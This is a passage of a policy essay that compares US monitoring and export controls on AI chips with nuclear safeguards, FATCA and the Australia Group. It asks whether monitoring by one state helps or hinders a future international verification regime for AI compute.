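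About 190 states have joined the NPT, and only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did. Graham and Shaw (1998) attribute the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 partly to a view that more nuclear-weapon states would harm international security. Thomas Graham had led the American effort at that year's conference. Some governments joined under pressure, and Singh describes the extension as forced on the world. But most members had a real interest in keeping the treaty, even though it was unequal.

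The disputes over the NPT, the suppliers' rules and the Additional Protocol concern four different kinds of inequality:

- in what a state may own or make
- in who has to admit inspectors
- in who gets the technology
- in who decides whether a state has broken the rules.

The American chip rules can be unequal in any of these ways without being unequal in the others.

### What a country may own or make

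The NPT forbids most states to have any nuclear weapons, whereas no American rule forbids a country to own AI chips. The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule came closest, but they never took practical effect. The January 2026 policy still aims to keep China's computing capabilities below those of the United States, which accepts no limit on its own capabilities.

Another provision of the November rule is more like the treaty's ban on making weapons. According to Holland & Knight, a chip factory anywhere in the world needs a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer counts as "authorized". A designer can be authorized only if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country on either of two lists of countries that BIS treats favorably. Israel is on neither list, so an Israeli start-up that has its AI chip made in Taiwan faces immediate disruption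 unless it already has approval. India has been on one of the lists since 2018, so an Indian designer can qualify.

Companies in countries outside the lists may design any chip, but they need American permission to have the most powerful designs manufactured. This makes countries unequal in their ability to make chips, and it has received far less attention than the license requirement for five countries. The permission requirement is milder than Article II of the NPT, because BIS can approve a request.

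### Who is inspected

American monitoring applies only to other countries, much as Article III of the NPT requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states, although the nuclear arrangement is slightly more equal. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American civilian nuclear plants, because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would put their own industries at a commercial disadvantage. All five nuclear-weapon states later signed agreements of this kind. These agreements are largely symbolic, since each state decides which sites to offer and the agency visits few of them. The US government has made no comparable offer for its data centers.

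Monitored countries are treated more equally than the critics suggest. The rental threshold applies in Germany and Japan as well as in Indonesia. The exemption frees American companies from the license requirement but not from the monitoring, so it is a poor example of unequal inspection.

### Who gets the technology

The exemption is a much better example of unequal access, because BIS can refuse chips to the Malaysian company in Johor but not to the American company next door.

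Different treatment is fair if there is a relevant difference. BIS justifies its list of five by the risk of diversion, and the evidence supports some special attention to Southeast Asia. Matthias Hendrichs, the Singapore adviser to AI companies, told CNA that most reported cases of chips or computing power reaching Chinese companies in the past two years had passed through the region. BIS could also argue that an American company is easier to punish because American courts can reach its assets and executives.

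That argument would justify a lighter procedure for companies that can be held to account, but the exemption depends on where a company is headquartered. A Malaysian telephone company with a clean record going back decades therefore does not qualify, while a cloud firm founded in Texas last month does if its supplier files the reports.

A Japanese cloud company that wanted to build in Johor would also need a license, although Japan is a treaty ally with strict export controls of its own. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have sought the same worldwide approval as an American company, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. The 2025 rule offered this approval to companies from a group of trusted countries, but the exemption of November 2026 covers only American companies. If BIS cared only about diversion, it would have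 little reason to exclude companies from Japan or Germany.

In 2025, companies from the middle tier could still apply for a national approval. With it, a single company could receive more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its entire country, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). That would have been about 300,000 H100s or more. But the law firm considered these companies to be at a "significant disadvantage" until they had the approval, because they would be racing one another for the national quota. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* predicted that the scarcity would raise prices, which would benefit the companies with worldwide approval.

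Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has proposed almost the opposite division. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepts the rule for American companies but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere. Lowyat.NET's *Anwar* adds that he was talking about factories as well as data centers. He told parliament that Malaysia could accept a requirement that American companies export the chips they make there to the United States, but not restrictions that keep Chinese and other companies from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets. In his view, Washington may give orders to American companies because they are American. The November rule instead requires a license from everyone except American companies.

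The nuclear suppliers also sell to some countries and refuse others, but they apply their conditions to a reactor in Brazil even if an American company owns it. In this respect, the chip rules discriminate more openly than the nuclear system.

### Who judges compliance

IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. In February 2006, for example, the board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The council can impose penalties, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states is a permanent member and can veto any penalty against itself or a friend. Singh's complaint that China went unpunished therefore describes a real weakness.

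In the chip system, BIS writes the rules, decides whether a company has broken them and chooses the penalty, and it also collects the information. It can also announce what its older rules meant, as it did when it claimed that some rentals had needed a license since 2023. A company that is refused a license may appeal, but only to a more senior official in the same agency, and a country cannot appeal at all. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) argues that a country in the middle tier had no international forum where it could contest its place, no right to an explanation and no appeal. The same is true of the five countries now, apart from a possible complaint at the World Trade Organization. Foreign governments may comment on the November rule until January, but BIS does not have to act on their comments.

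BIS's position also gives it information that the host government lacks. According to *Anwar*, Malaysia's trade minister has urged the United States to give his government a list of the local companies and data center operators that import the restricted Nvidia chips, saying he needs it to monitor the chips and enforce the rules. Under the IAEA system, by contrast, a state first declares its own nuclear material and inspectors then check the declaration.

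This is probably the most serious of the four inequalities, because it makes the others hard to correct. If BIS wrongly decides that Thailand is high-risk, Thailand can only try to persuade BIS otherwise.

### Consent and promises in return

Countries without nuclear weapons helped shape the NPT. The drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted in August 1967 had no article on disarmament and no time limit. The draft contained both by the time the Eighteen-Nation Committee reported to the General Assembly on 14 March 1968. The assembly endorsed the treaty that June by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India and Brazil. Each state could then decide whether to join, and a member may leave on three months' notice.

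BIS did not negotiate the November rule with the five countries, and the rule took effect on the day it was published. A Malaysian operator can avoid future obligations by not buying American chips, but it cannot withdraw from the obligations BIS has attached to chips it already owns. Singh complained in 1998 that the nuclear test ban treaty put pressure on countries that did not want to join it. That complaint fits the chip rules better than the NPT, which never bound India.

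The United States also promises less in return than the NPT's nuclear-weapon states do. A government that cooperates may get more licenses, but BIS has not committed to approving any number of them. The American rules have no equivalent of the treaty's Article IV or Article VI, so the United States does not undertake to share its AI technology or to limit its own computing power. The five nuclear-weapon states have a poor record on disarmament, but other countries can cite the treaty when they criticize that record, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice unanimously confirmed the duty to negotiate.

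The best defence of the NPT is that each member gains from its neighbours' restraint. This applies only partly to the chip rules, because a host country gains from them only if it wants China to have less computing power. Japan does, and so probably does India, which has a disputed border with China. The benefit to Indonesia or Brazil is much less obvious. They accept burdens for the sake of a rivalry between other countries, and receive no assurance about how the United States will use its own chips.

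### Status that can change

The American rules are less rigid than the NPT, because a country's standing under them can improve quickly. China's did when the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened its policy on H200 sales in January 2026, whereas India's class under the NPT will be the same in 2050 as it was in 1970. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a government could have doubled its country's cap by giving satisfactory security commitments, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

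The United States can lower a country's status in a day, just as it can raise it. Singapore's cooperation did not keep it off the list of five, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to downgrade countries that tolerate evasion. An investor who expects to use a data center for 15 years may find a fixed disadvantage easier to plan for than a favorable status that could disappear.

The 2025 tiers took account of shared security interests but also of how well a country prevented diversion, so a country's place did not simply follow its alliances. Poland and the Baltic states, all members of NATO, were in the middle tier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* expected them to feel slighted, "and bitterly so". Status under the American rules seems to depend on Washington's current judgment of a country, in which alliance is one consideration among several. This account is less cynical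 than the critics' version, but it is hardly more reassuring to other governments, because they cannot be sure that Washington's judgment of them will be the same next year.

The Trump administration has accepted part of the complaint. When it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted in Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025)). Eighteen months later, it put five countries in a lower class and threatened to do the same to others.

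### Chips and the bomb in writing on AI

Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, makes the fullest comparison in a June 2026 post for Völkerrechtsblog. He calls the chip tiers "structurally similar" to the NPT, because a powerful state sorted the others into classes of trust, and considers them worse in one respect, because nobody negotiated them. The tiers were no longer in effect by then, but the November rule has made much of his argument relevant again. His appeal to the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development is weaker, because the declaration is not binding and the United States cast the only vote against it.

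MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, also likened the 2025 tiers to the American treatment of nuclear technology during the Cold War. It used the comparison to predict that countries in the middle would have to choose sides, and did not say whether this was fair.

Others do not object in principle to dividing countries into classes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that the Trump administration keep some version of the country tiers, treat partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and use chips as leverage. Better treatment would satisfy a government that objects to its own place in the tiers, as India's often has, but not one that objects to Washington ranking countries at all.

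People who reject the nuclear comparison usually argue that AI is mainly a civilian technology. Vajiram & Ravi, a company that prepares Indians for the civil service examinations, teaches this as one of the flaws of the AI Diffusion Rule. The difference is real, but it does not help the American side much. A chip that can train either a medical model or a weapons system is more like a reactor, which can produce electricity or plutonium, than a warhead. In 1967 Trivedi was prepared to tolerate discrimination in warheads but not in peaceful technology, which includes most AI chips.

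The chip rules can also be called unfair without mentioning nuclear weapons, as the Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* does by drawing on three philosophers. It takes from Aaron James the idea that trade must offer fair gains to all participants, which controls aimed at China may deny to poorer countries. It uses Laura Valentini's work to argue that a state that coerces people abroad must be able to justify this to them. Charles Beitz's work suggests that when economies depend on one another, access to essential resources becomes a matter of justice. The essay grants that national security is a legitimate concern but warns that it easily becomes a cover for protectionism.

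The argument about coercion is the most persuasive of the three when applied to monitoring, because it requires the US to justify unequal treatment, not to provide equal shares. BIS could justify closer checks to Thailand by pointing to a record of diverted shipments, for example. It would have a much harder time explaining to a Japanese company in Johor why an American competitor needs no license.

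Kumar wants publicly stated criteria, a say for the affected states and some form of review. He acknowledges that any criteria would again sort countries into classes, and that technologically strong countries would have the most influence over them. He still thinks shared rules would be an improvement, and cites the shift from CoCom, the committee through which Western governments controlled exports to the Soviet bloc, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996. Wassenaar had more members, including Russia, and published its control lists. India was not admitted until 2017, and China is still not a member.

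## Does monitoring by one state obstruct or prepare universal verification?

Shared rules for AI chips would be of little use if nobody could check whether states followed them. Universal verification means checking AI computing power under an agreement that binds all its parties, including the United States, but no such agreement exists. Some critics of US monitoring think it is making one harder to reach, while some supporters think it is helping to prepare for one.

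### The two arguments

The argument that monitoring obstructs a treaty runs as follows:

1. The devices and forms that track AI chips across borders serve American rules, so buyers come to see any such device as an American instrument.
2. Buyers who can do so switch to chips outside the system, mainly Chinese ones.
3. The share of the world's computing power that anyone monitors falls.
4. When governments finally negotiate a treaty, they distrust its methods from the start, and many chips have never appeared in any record.

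The opposite argument has five steps:

1. To enforce its rules, the United States has to develop ways of locating and counting chips, and smugglers put them to the test.
2. Chip sellers and data centers build up records of where chips are and who uses them.
3. Inspectors learn how to check a data center.
4. Operators and host countries get used to disclosing information.
5. An international body takes over the tools, the records and the people.

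Both arguments could be partly right, since the United States might develop excellent tools that no other government will accept. The last step in each argument concerns a treaty that nobody has negotiated, so current evidence can test only the earlier steps.

### China's move away from Nvidia

China has largely stopped buying Nvidia's data center chips. Before the 2022 controls, it accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the company's data center revenue. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. That was about 2.2% of Nvidia's total data center revenue of $107.6 billion (NVIDIA, 2026).

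In August, Nvidia described its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero, according to The Standard. Sales improved in the autumn, but only briefly. Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and it assumes no revenue from data center chips there in the next quarter. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why.

American refusals cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commerce Department had approved about 880,000 chips for China. If an H200 costs about $27,000, $2.4 billion buys roughly 90,000, a tenth of the number approved. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" as China tries to build its own chips. He also thought the Chinese were probably many years behind.

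Chinese officials have discouraged such purchases since the summer of 2025. In August, Bloomberg reported that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, according to the Financial Times, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centers could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those in early construction had to remove foreign ones.

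### Monitoring, denial or industrial policy

Monitoring came too late to explain most of China's shift toward domestic chips. China set up its first large state fund for the chip industry in 2014, and Huawei launched its Ascend 910 chip in 2019. The United States cut Huawei off from most American technology in 2019 and 2020, and restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to all of China in 2022. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same month, so Nvidia had lost much of the market while location tracking was still only a proposal. Huang was arguing against export controls and had a reason to exaggerate the loss, but the order of events does not depend on his exact figures.

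The rest of the decline is harder to explain. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, denying China the chips. When it let sales resume, China's regulator raised concerns about tracking and remote shutdown. The Financial Times reported that Chinese officials also had another motive. They were offended that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said the aim of the sales was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

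The rule for state-funded data centers applies to all foreign AI chips, which looks more like industrial policy than a response to one tracking device. But AMD and Intel, like Nvidia, are subject to American law, so an official who feared future US tracking requirements might have written the same rule.

Chinese companies seem to mind the monitoring much less than Chinese regulators do. They have bought smuggled Nvidia chips and rented large amounts of capacity in Johor, where a foreign operator can see how much they use. If the United States stopped all tracking but kept its other restrictions, China would probably still favor its own chips. If the United States sold China its best chips without conditions, many Chinese companies would want them, and Beijing would have to decide whether to let them buy. Monitoring has therefore been a minor cause of China's preference for its own chips so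 far. It gave regulators a security argument for a policy they already had other reasons to adopt.

### Chinese chips at home and abroad

Chinese chips are gaining market share in China. The research firm IDC estimated that domestic companies supplied about 41% of the AI chips shipped there in 2025, including around 800,000 from Huawei, according to Reuters. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Shipments can include chips from stock, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a gap of that size suggests that Washington knows little about chips outside its system.

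Other countries show much less sign of a switch. Malaysia quickly withdrew its plan to use Ascend chips, and Serpro's talks with Huawei in Brazil have not yet led to a delivery.

Buyers there may have little choice for now, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export and using them could bring trouble with BIS. If Huawei could offer Indonesia 50,000 good chips next year, the number of buyers who accepted would indicate how much they dislike the American conditions. So far the obstruction argument's second step, the switch to other chips, has happened mainly in China and mainly for reasons other than monitoring. Less intrusive monitoring will not win back a customer who left because the US refused a license.

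### How a falling share limits what BIS can see

Whatever the cause, BIS will see less of the world's computing power if buyers use fewer American chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI chips today and 300 a few years from now. The numbers in this table are invented to show the effect and are not estimates:

| Place | All chips today | American chips today | All chips later | American chips later |
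|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| China | 15 | 9 | 45 | 5 |
| Other countries | 25 | 25 | 75 | 60 |
| World | 100 | 94 | 300 | 245 |

The American share of the world's chips falls from 94% to 82%, but it falls further outside the United States, which is the only place BIS monitors chips. Today 34 of the 40 units abroad are American, so monitoring could cover at most 85% of all units abroad. Later 65 of 120 are American, and the maximum is 54%.

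Even that assumes BIS can account for every American chip abroad. If smuggling and poor records hid a fifth of them, BIS could see 52 of the 120, or 43%. BIS also claims authority over many Chinese chips, but that claim will not get a Huawei data center in Guizhou to report to it.

In this example, the number of chips the monitoring can reach nearly doubles, from 34 to 65 units, so officials could easily believe that their system was working better than ever. Over the same period, the number abroad that it cannot reach rises from 6 to 55. Most of those 55 are in China, where the monitoring could cover 9 of 15 units today but only 5 of 45 later. A universal system would have to count all 300 units, including the 180 in the United States, for which the export rules require no reports.

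### The US-China dialogue on AI

If the United States and China ever agree on checks, the most likely starting point is the dialogue on AI that they began in September 2026. So far they have used it to discuss other risks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first dialogue during that month's trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes it as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned another dialogue for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

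Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. He also mentioned the incident channel, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working yet. The published accounts of his speech do not mention counting chips, inspecting data centers or sharing records.

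BIS announced its remote access rule six days later, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* notes that China's official summary did not address the chip restrictions. The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

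Neither the US nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with their understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden made a similar statement about decisions to use nuclear weapons, also without any means of checking it. Chip monitoring would hardly help with either promise, because an inspector can count the chips in a military data center without learning whether an officer approved a strike.

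聯合新聞網 reported that the governments had scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November. Neither appears to have published an account of it by early December.

These talks are evidence against the strongest form of the obstruction argument, that resentment of American monitoring makes cooperation on AI impossible. China threatened countermeasures on 17 November, yet its president discussed AI risks with Trump two days later. But the talks did not depend on the monitoring. An incident channel relies on what each government chooses to report about itself, so it can work without BIS records.

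China and the United States also disagree about who should govern AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, when asked whether the bilateral dialogue would be enough, said the United Nations should be the main channel. Xi has suggested that his proposed World AI Cooperation Organization could set rules, as Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports, while Washington rejects global governance of AI. Trump said after the September summit that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". The two countries therefore have not agreed on who would run an international body that could take over the American records, and Trump is not offering to give such a body access to anything.

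### What the monitoring has produced so far

The best evidence for the preparation argument is technical. A location check has worked in a demonstration, and customers already use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, although the service covers far fewer chips than Nvidia sells each quarter. But Nvidia is an American company, and it controls the service and installed the secret keys in the chips. China's treatment of the H20 in 2025 suggests that the tool's origin would be a serious problem in a treaty, however accurate the tool was.

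Records may prove more useful than tools. An inspector arriving in 2032 would need to know how many chips a country should have, and shipping records from 2026 would help establish that. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in 1991. Inspectors spent about two years checking South Africa's declarations against old operating records that its uranium plants had kept for other reasons. BIS's records could serve the same purpose for chips in Malaysia, if a future US government agreed to share them.

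Trained inspectors are scarce. BIS has only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and counting servers is a small part of their work. In November it abolished the approval scheme, which would have given inspectors regular practice. It now depends mainly on companies' paperwork, which gives practice to compliance lawyers rather than inspectors.

Malaysia and Indonesia both plan to impose more requirements on their data centers. A treaty could build on a national register like the one Malaysia is planning, because the host government would run it. But a treaty would need to count all AI chips, not only those under US export controls, and Malaysia will have no reason to count the rest as long as the register's purpose is to satisfy the US government.

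### From American inspectors to the IAEA

Three older systems of checks or controls began with one country or a small group. Of these, nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for the argument that monitoring by one state prepares the way for universal verification.

In 1954 Congress relaxed the secrecy around nuclear technology, and over the next few years the United States signed about 40 agreements to help other countries with civilian nuclear energy. These countries promised to use the technology peacefully and agreed to admit American inspectors. Japan signed such an agreement in 1955 and in 1957 started its first research reactor, supplied by an American company.

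The IAEA opened that same year with a right to inspect but almost nothing to inspect, because countries preferred to buy directly from the United States. There was also opposition to its safeguards. At the 1956 conference on the agency's founding statute, India's chief atomic scientist, Homi Bhabha, objected that they would bind only those countries that needed outside help. The Soviet Union was hostile for years. The transfer then happened in stages:

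- **1959:** Japan asked the agency for three tonnes of uranium for a research reactor, which gave the agency its first material to safeguard.
- **1961:** The agency's board adopted its first safeguards rules, for reactors below 100 megawatts.
- **1962:** The United States opened four of its own small reactors to the agency's inspectors, partly to give them practice.
- **1963:** The Soviet Union dropped its opposition. Japan, the United States and the agency agreed that the agency would take over the American inspections in Japan.

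Other buyers followed, and by 1970 the agency was applying safeguards in about 30 countries. The United States normally suspended its own right to inspect while the agency was inspecting, but could use it again if the agency stopped. Japanese operators still had to keep the same promise of peaceful use, but international officials now checked that they did.

Washington had practical reasons to give up this power. Buyers accepted the agency's inspectors more readily, and outsiders found them more credible. Canada and Britain were also starting to export reactors, and a seller with lighter conditions could have taken business from American companies. A common inspector removed some of the advantage of offering lighter conditions. The United States could face a similar problem if Huawei starts exporting chips in large numbers without conditions. A falling American market share, which worries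 people about monitoring, might then become Washington's best reason to accept an international system.

After the United States handed inspections over to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Japan still needed American consent to extract plutonium from fuel that the United States had supplied. In 1977 the Carter administration objected to Japan's new reprocessing plant at Tokai, even though the agency's inspectors could monitor it, and the plant opened only after months of negotiation. The United States could likewise transfer the monitoring of chips to an international body and still refuse export licenses.

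When the NPT came into force in 1970, the IAEA already had rules, staff and years of practice, much of it from the American agreements. Transferring inspections from the United States to the agency did little to address the complaint about inequality, since most of the inspected countries were still buyers. It also didn't win over India. The agency took over the checks on India's American-built reactors at Tarapur in 1971, but in 1974 India tested a bomb made with plutonium from a different reactor, which the agency did not inspect.

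### FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) resembles the chip rules more closely, because one state had private companies do the monitoring under threat of exclusion. Congress passed it in March 2010 to catch Americans who hid money abroad. It required foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority. A bank that refused would lose 30% of certain payments it received from the United States.

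Foreign governments and banks objected that with FATCA the United States was legislating for the whole world. A bank in Germany could also break German privacy law by sending a customer's details directly to Washington. In February 2012 the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain announced a way to avoid this, in which banks would report to their own governments, which would pass the information on under an agreement with the United States. More than 100 governments eventually made FATCA agreements, most of them of this type.

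European governments then saw that they could use the system too. If a German bank had to identify its American customers, it could also identify its French ones and report their accounts to France. The G20 group of large economies backed automatic exchange of this information in 2013. In July 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, approved the Common Reporting Standard. It took much of its design from the FATCA agreements but based reporting on where people live for tax purposes, whereas FATCA also covers American citizens who live abroad.

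The first exchanges took place in September 2017. In 2022, governments exchanged information on more than 120 million accounts worth almost €12 trillion, according to the OECD. China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore all take part. Their participation suggests that such governments will accept intrusive reporting when they receive the same kind of information they give.

The United States never joined. It relies on FATCA and sends some partners information in return, but less than it receives. For example, it may report the interest on a foreigner's American bank account but not the balance, and often not who is behind a company that owns the account. Its agreements acknowledged the need for equal exchange and promised that it would seek the necessary legislation, but Congress did not pass it. The European Parliament was still complaining about this in 2018. Tax experts now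 often describe the United States as an attractive place for foreigners to hide money.

FATCA therefore prepared the way for a nearly universal system that does not include the United States. The threat of American penalties made banks build the reporting systems, and other governments made the exchange of information reciprocal. So far, Malaysia's planned chip register resembles FATCA, because operators would report only what interests the US government. It would look much more like the Common Reporting Standard if it counted all AI chips and Malaysia exchanged the results with other countries on equal terms.

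### The Australia Group

In 1984 United Nations investigators confirmed that chemical weapons had been used against Iran in its war with Iraq. Western companies had sold Iraq much of what it needed to make them. Many of the chemicals involved have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas. In June 1985, at Australia's suggestion, 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels to coordinate their export licenses. They became known as the Australia Group, which controls what its members sell. The group has no inspectors, so it is an example of several states denying exports together rather than one state monitoring others.

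Governments were already negotiating a treaty on chemical weapons, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. It prohibits chemical weapons for every party and has its own inspectorate in The Hague, which visits chemical plants in the United States as well as in India and China. Article XI bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention and would impede peaceful trade in chemicals.

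Developing countries took this to mean that the Australia Group's controls should end, at least for countries that had joined the treaty. In August 1992 Australia's delegate had said on the group's behalf that members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for treaty parties that fully complied. But the members kept the controls and later extended their lists to more chemicals. The group now has 43 participants, including the European Union.

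Iran, Pakistan and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement have objected ever since. They argue that a country which has given up chemical weapons and admits inspectors has proved its good faith, and should not face extra conditions from a private club. The Australia Group's members answer that the treaty also forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons, and that they use export licenses to comply. Syria strengthened their case, because it joined the convention in 2013 and international investigators later found that its air force had used chemical weapons in 2017 and 2018.

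The convention worked despite the dispute. It has 193 parties, and by July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all members' declared stockpiles, the last of which were American. India, once a critic of such export control groups, joined the Australia Group in January 2018. But the complaint has continued for more than thirty years after the negotiations, and China's 2021 UN resolution on peaceful technology drew on the same grievance. Countries that accept a future AI treaty could be in the same position as the convention's developing members, still subject to American license requirements after admitting international inspectors to their data centers.

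### What decided the outcomes

Nuclear safeguards became international because the United States transferred control of them. Reciprocity played a small part, since the United States opened four of its own reactors to inspection only as a voluntary gesture. In the tax case, the United States transferred nothing and still runs FATCA. Other governments could copy the American system without permission, and a common standard attracted them because it was reciprocal among them. The Australia Group did not transfer its decisions to the new inspectorate in The Hague or give other countries a say in them, so its controls continued to cause resentment, while the Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded for other reasons.

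None of the three histories supports the claim that monitoring or control by one side makes a later agreement impossible. Japan accepted American inspectors in the 1950s and international ones in the 1960s, and governments that resented FATCA were using its methods within a few years. UNSCOM is the better example of lasting damage, since American agencies used its international inspections for their own spying. Distrust seems to do the most harm when the inspected country has evidence that the monitoring state misused what it learned.

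But neither transfer nor reciprocity happened automatically. The United States chose to involve the IAEA, and European governments chose to build their own exchange. The American chip rules include no plan to transfer the checks to anyone else and no offer of reciprocity.

Other governments could follow the tax example and exchange information on chips among themselves. Singapore, Malaysia, Japan and the European Union could each register all large data centers on their territory and share the totals. This would help, but less than exchanging information does in taxation. France can use a report on a French taxpayer's account in Singapore even if American banks report nothing to it. But a system for AI chips that left out the United States would miss what is probably the largest national stock, and China would have little reason to open its data centers to such a system.

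## What changes would answer the objections?

Researchers have suggested ways for the United States to open its own data centers to inspection, as a universal system would require. They have also proposed international inspectors, jointly held keys, reports that give only a yes or no, and security hardware that every party can examine. Most of these measures exist only as proposals, and all of them would take some control away from BIS.

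### Opening American data centers

If Malaysian inspectors could count servers in Virginia as BIS officers count them in Johor, the inspections would be hard to call discriminatory. But the license requirement would still be unequal, and two governments would collect information instead of one.

Such checks need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides watch the gates where chips enter and leave a data center. Existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if the two sides could monitor them jointly, and the system could be ready in under two years. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with missile factories. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors checked what left a plant in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

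Two recent plans for outside scrutiny of American AI companies would examine their AI systems, but neither would let a foreign government count chips. In September 2026, American AI companies signed a voluntary agreement to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wants outside evaluators to have continuing access while a company trains a model. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that this is only a proposal, and that Chinese rules don't give outside evaluators such a role either.

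How much the United States would lose depends on how long it expects its lead to last. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Both could gain from the warning this gives if neither expected a small lead to become permanent. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to join, and Trump says the United States is well ahead.

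Even two willing governments may disagree about how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Inspections were needed to tell underground tests from earthquakes, but inspectors could also use them to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

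The United States could make a more limited offer by opening a few civilian data centers of its choice to inspection, as it did with its reactors. A suspicious buyer would object that the important chips are in other buildings. Malaysia would also struggle to find engineers to send to inspect data centers in Virginia, so the right to inspect would be much more useful to China than to Malaysia.

### Inspectors employed by an international body

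A shared inspectorate would solve the staffing problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international body that would approve a common security device for AI chips and oversee its manufacture. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the device, which combines a tamper-proof casing with an extra processor that can verify how the chip is used.

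The body would also keep a registry of chip factories, powerful chips and large data centers. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating and probably report it to the body. If the body sent nothing back to the agencies, this would resemble Hans Blix's rule for the UN inspectors in Iraq.

The registry could start in Taiwan. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that no company matches the scale at which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does advanced packaging, a late step in making the best AI chips. Taiwan is not a UN member, which would complicate this, though the IAEA inspects nuclear plants there. TSMC's records would not cover chips that Huawei makes in China, so China would have to admit inspectors to its factories.

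Cost is a minor obstacle to monitoring. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on safeguards at about 1,300 nuclear sites, about the price of 6,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Inspectors of this kind would answer much of the objection about jurisdiction, because the host country would have agreed to them by treaty. They would also weaken the complaint that BIS is judge in its own case, because BIS would no longer decide alone whether a data center had broken the rules, though it could still refuse licenses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IAEA likewise checks compliance and leaves enforcement to states.

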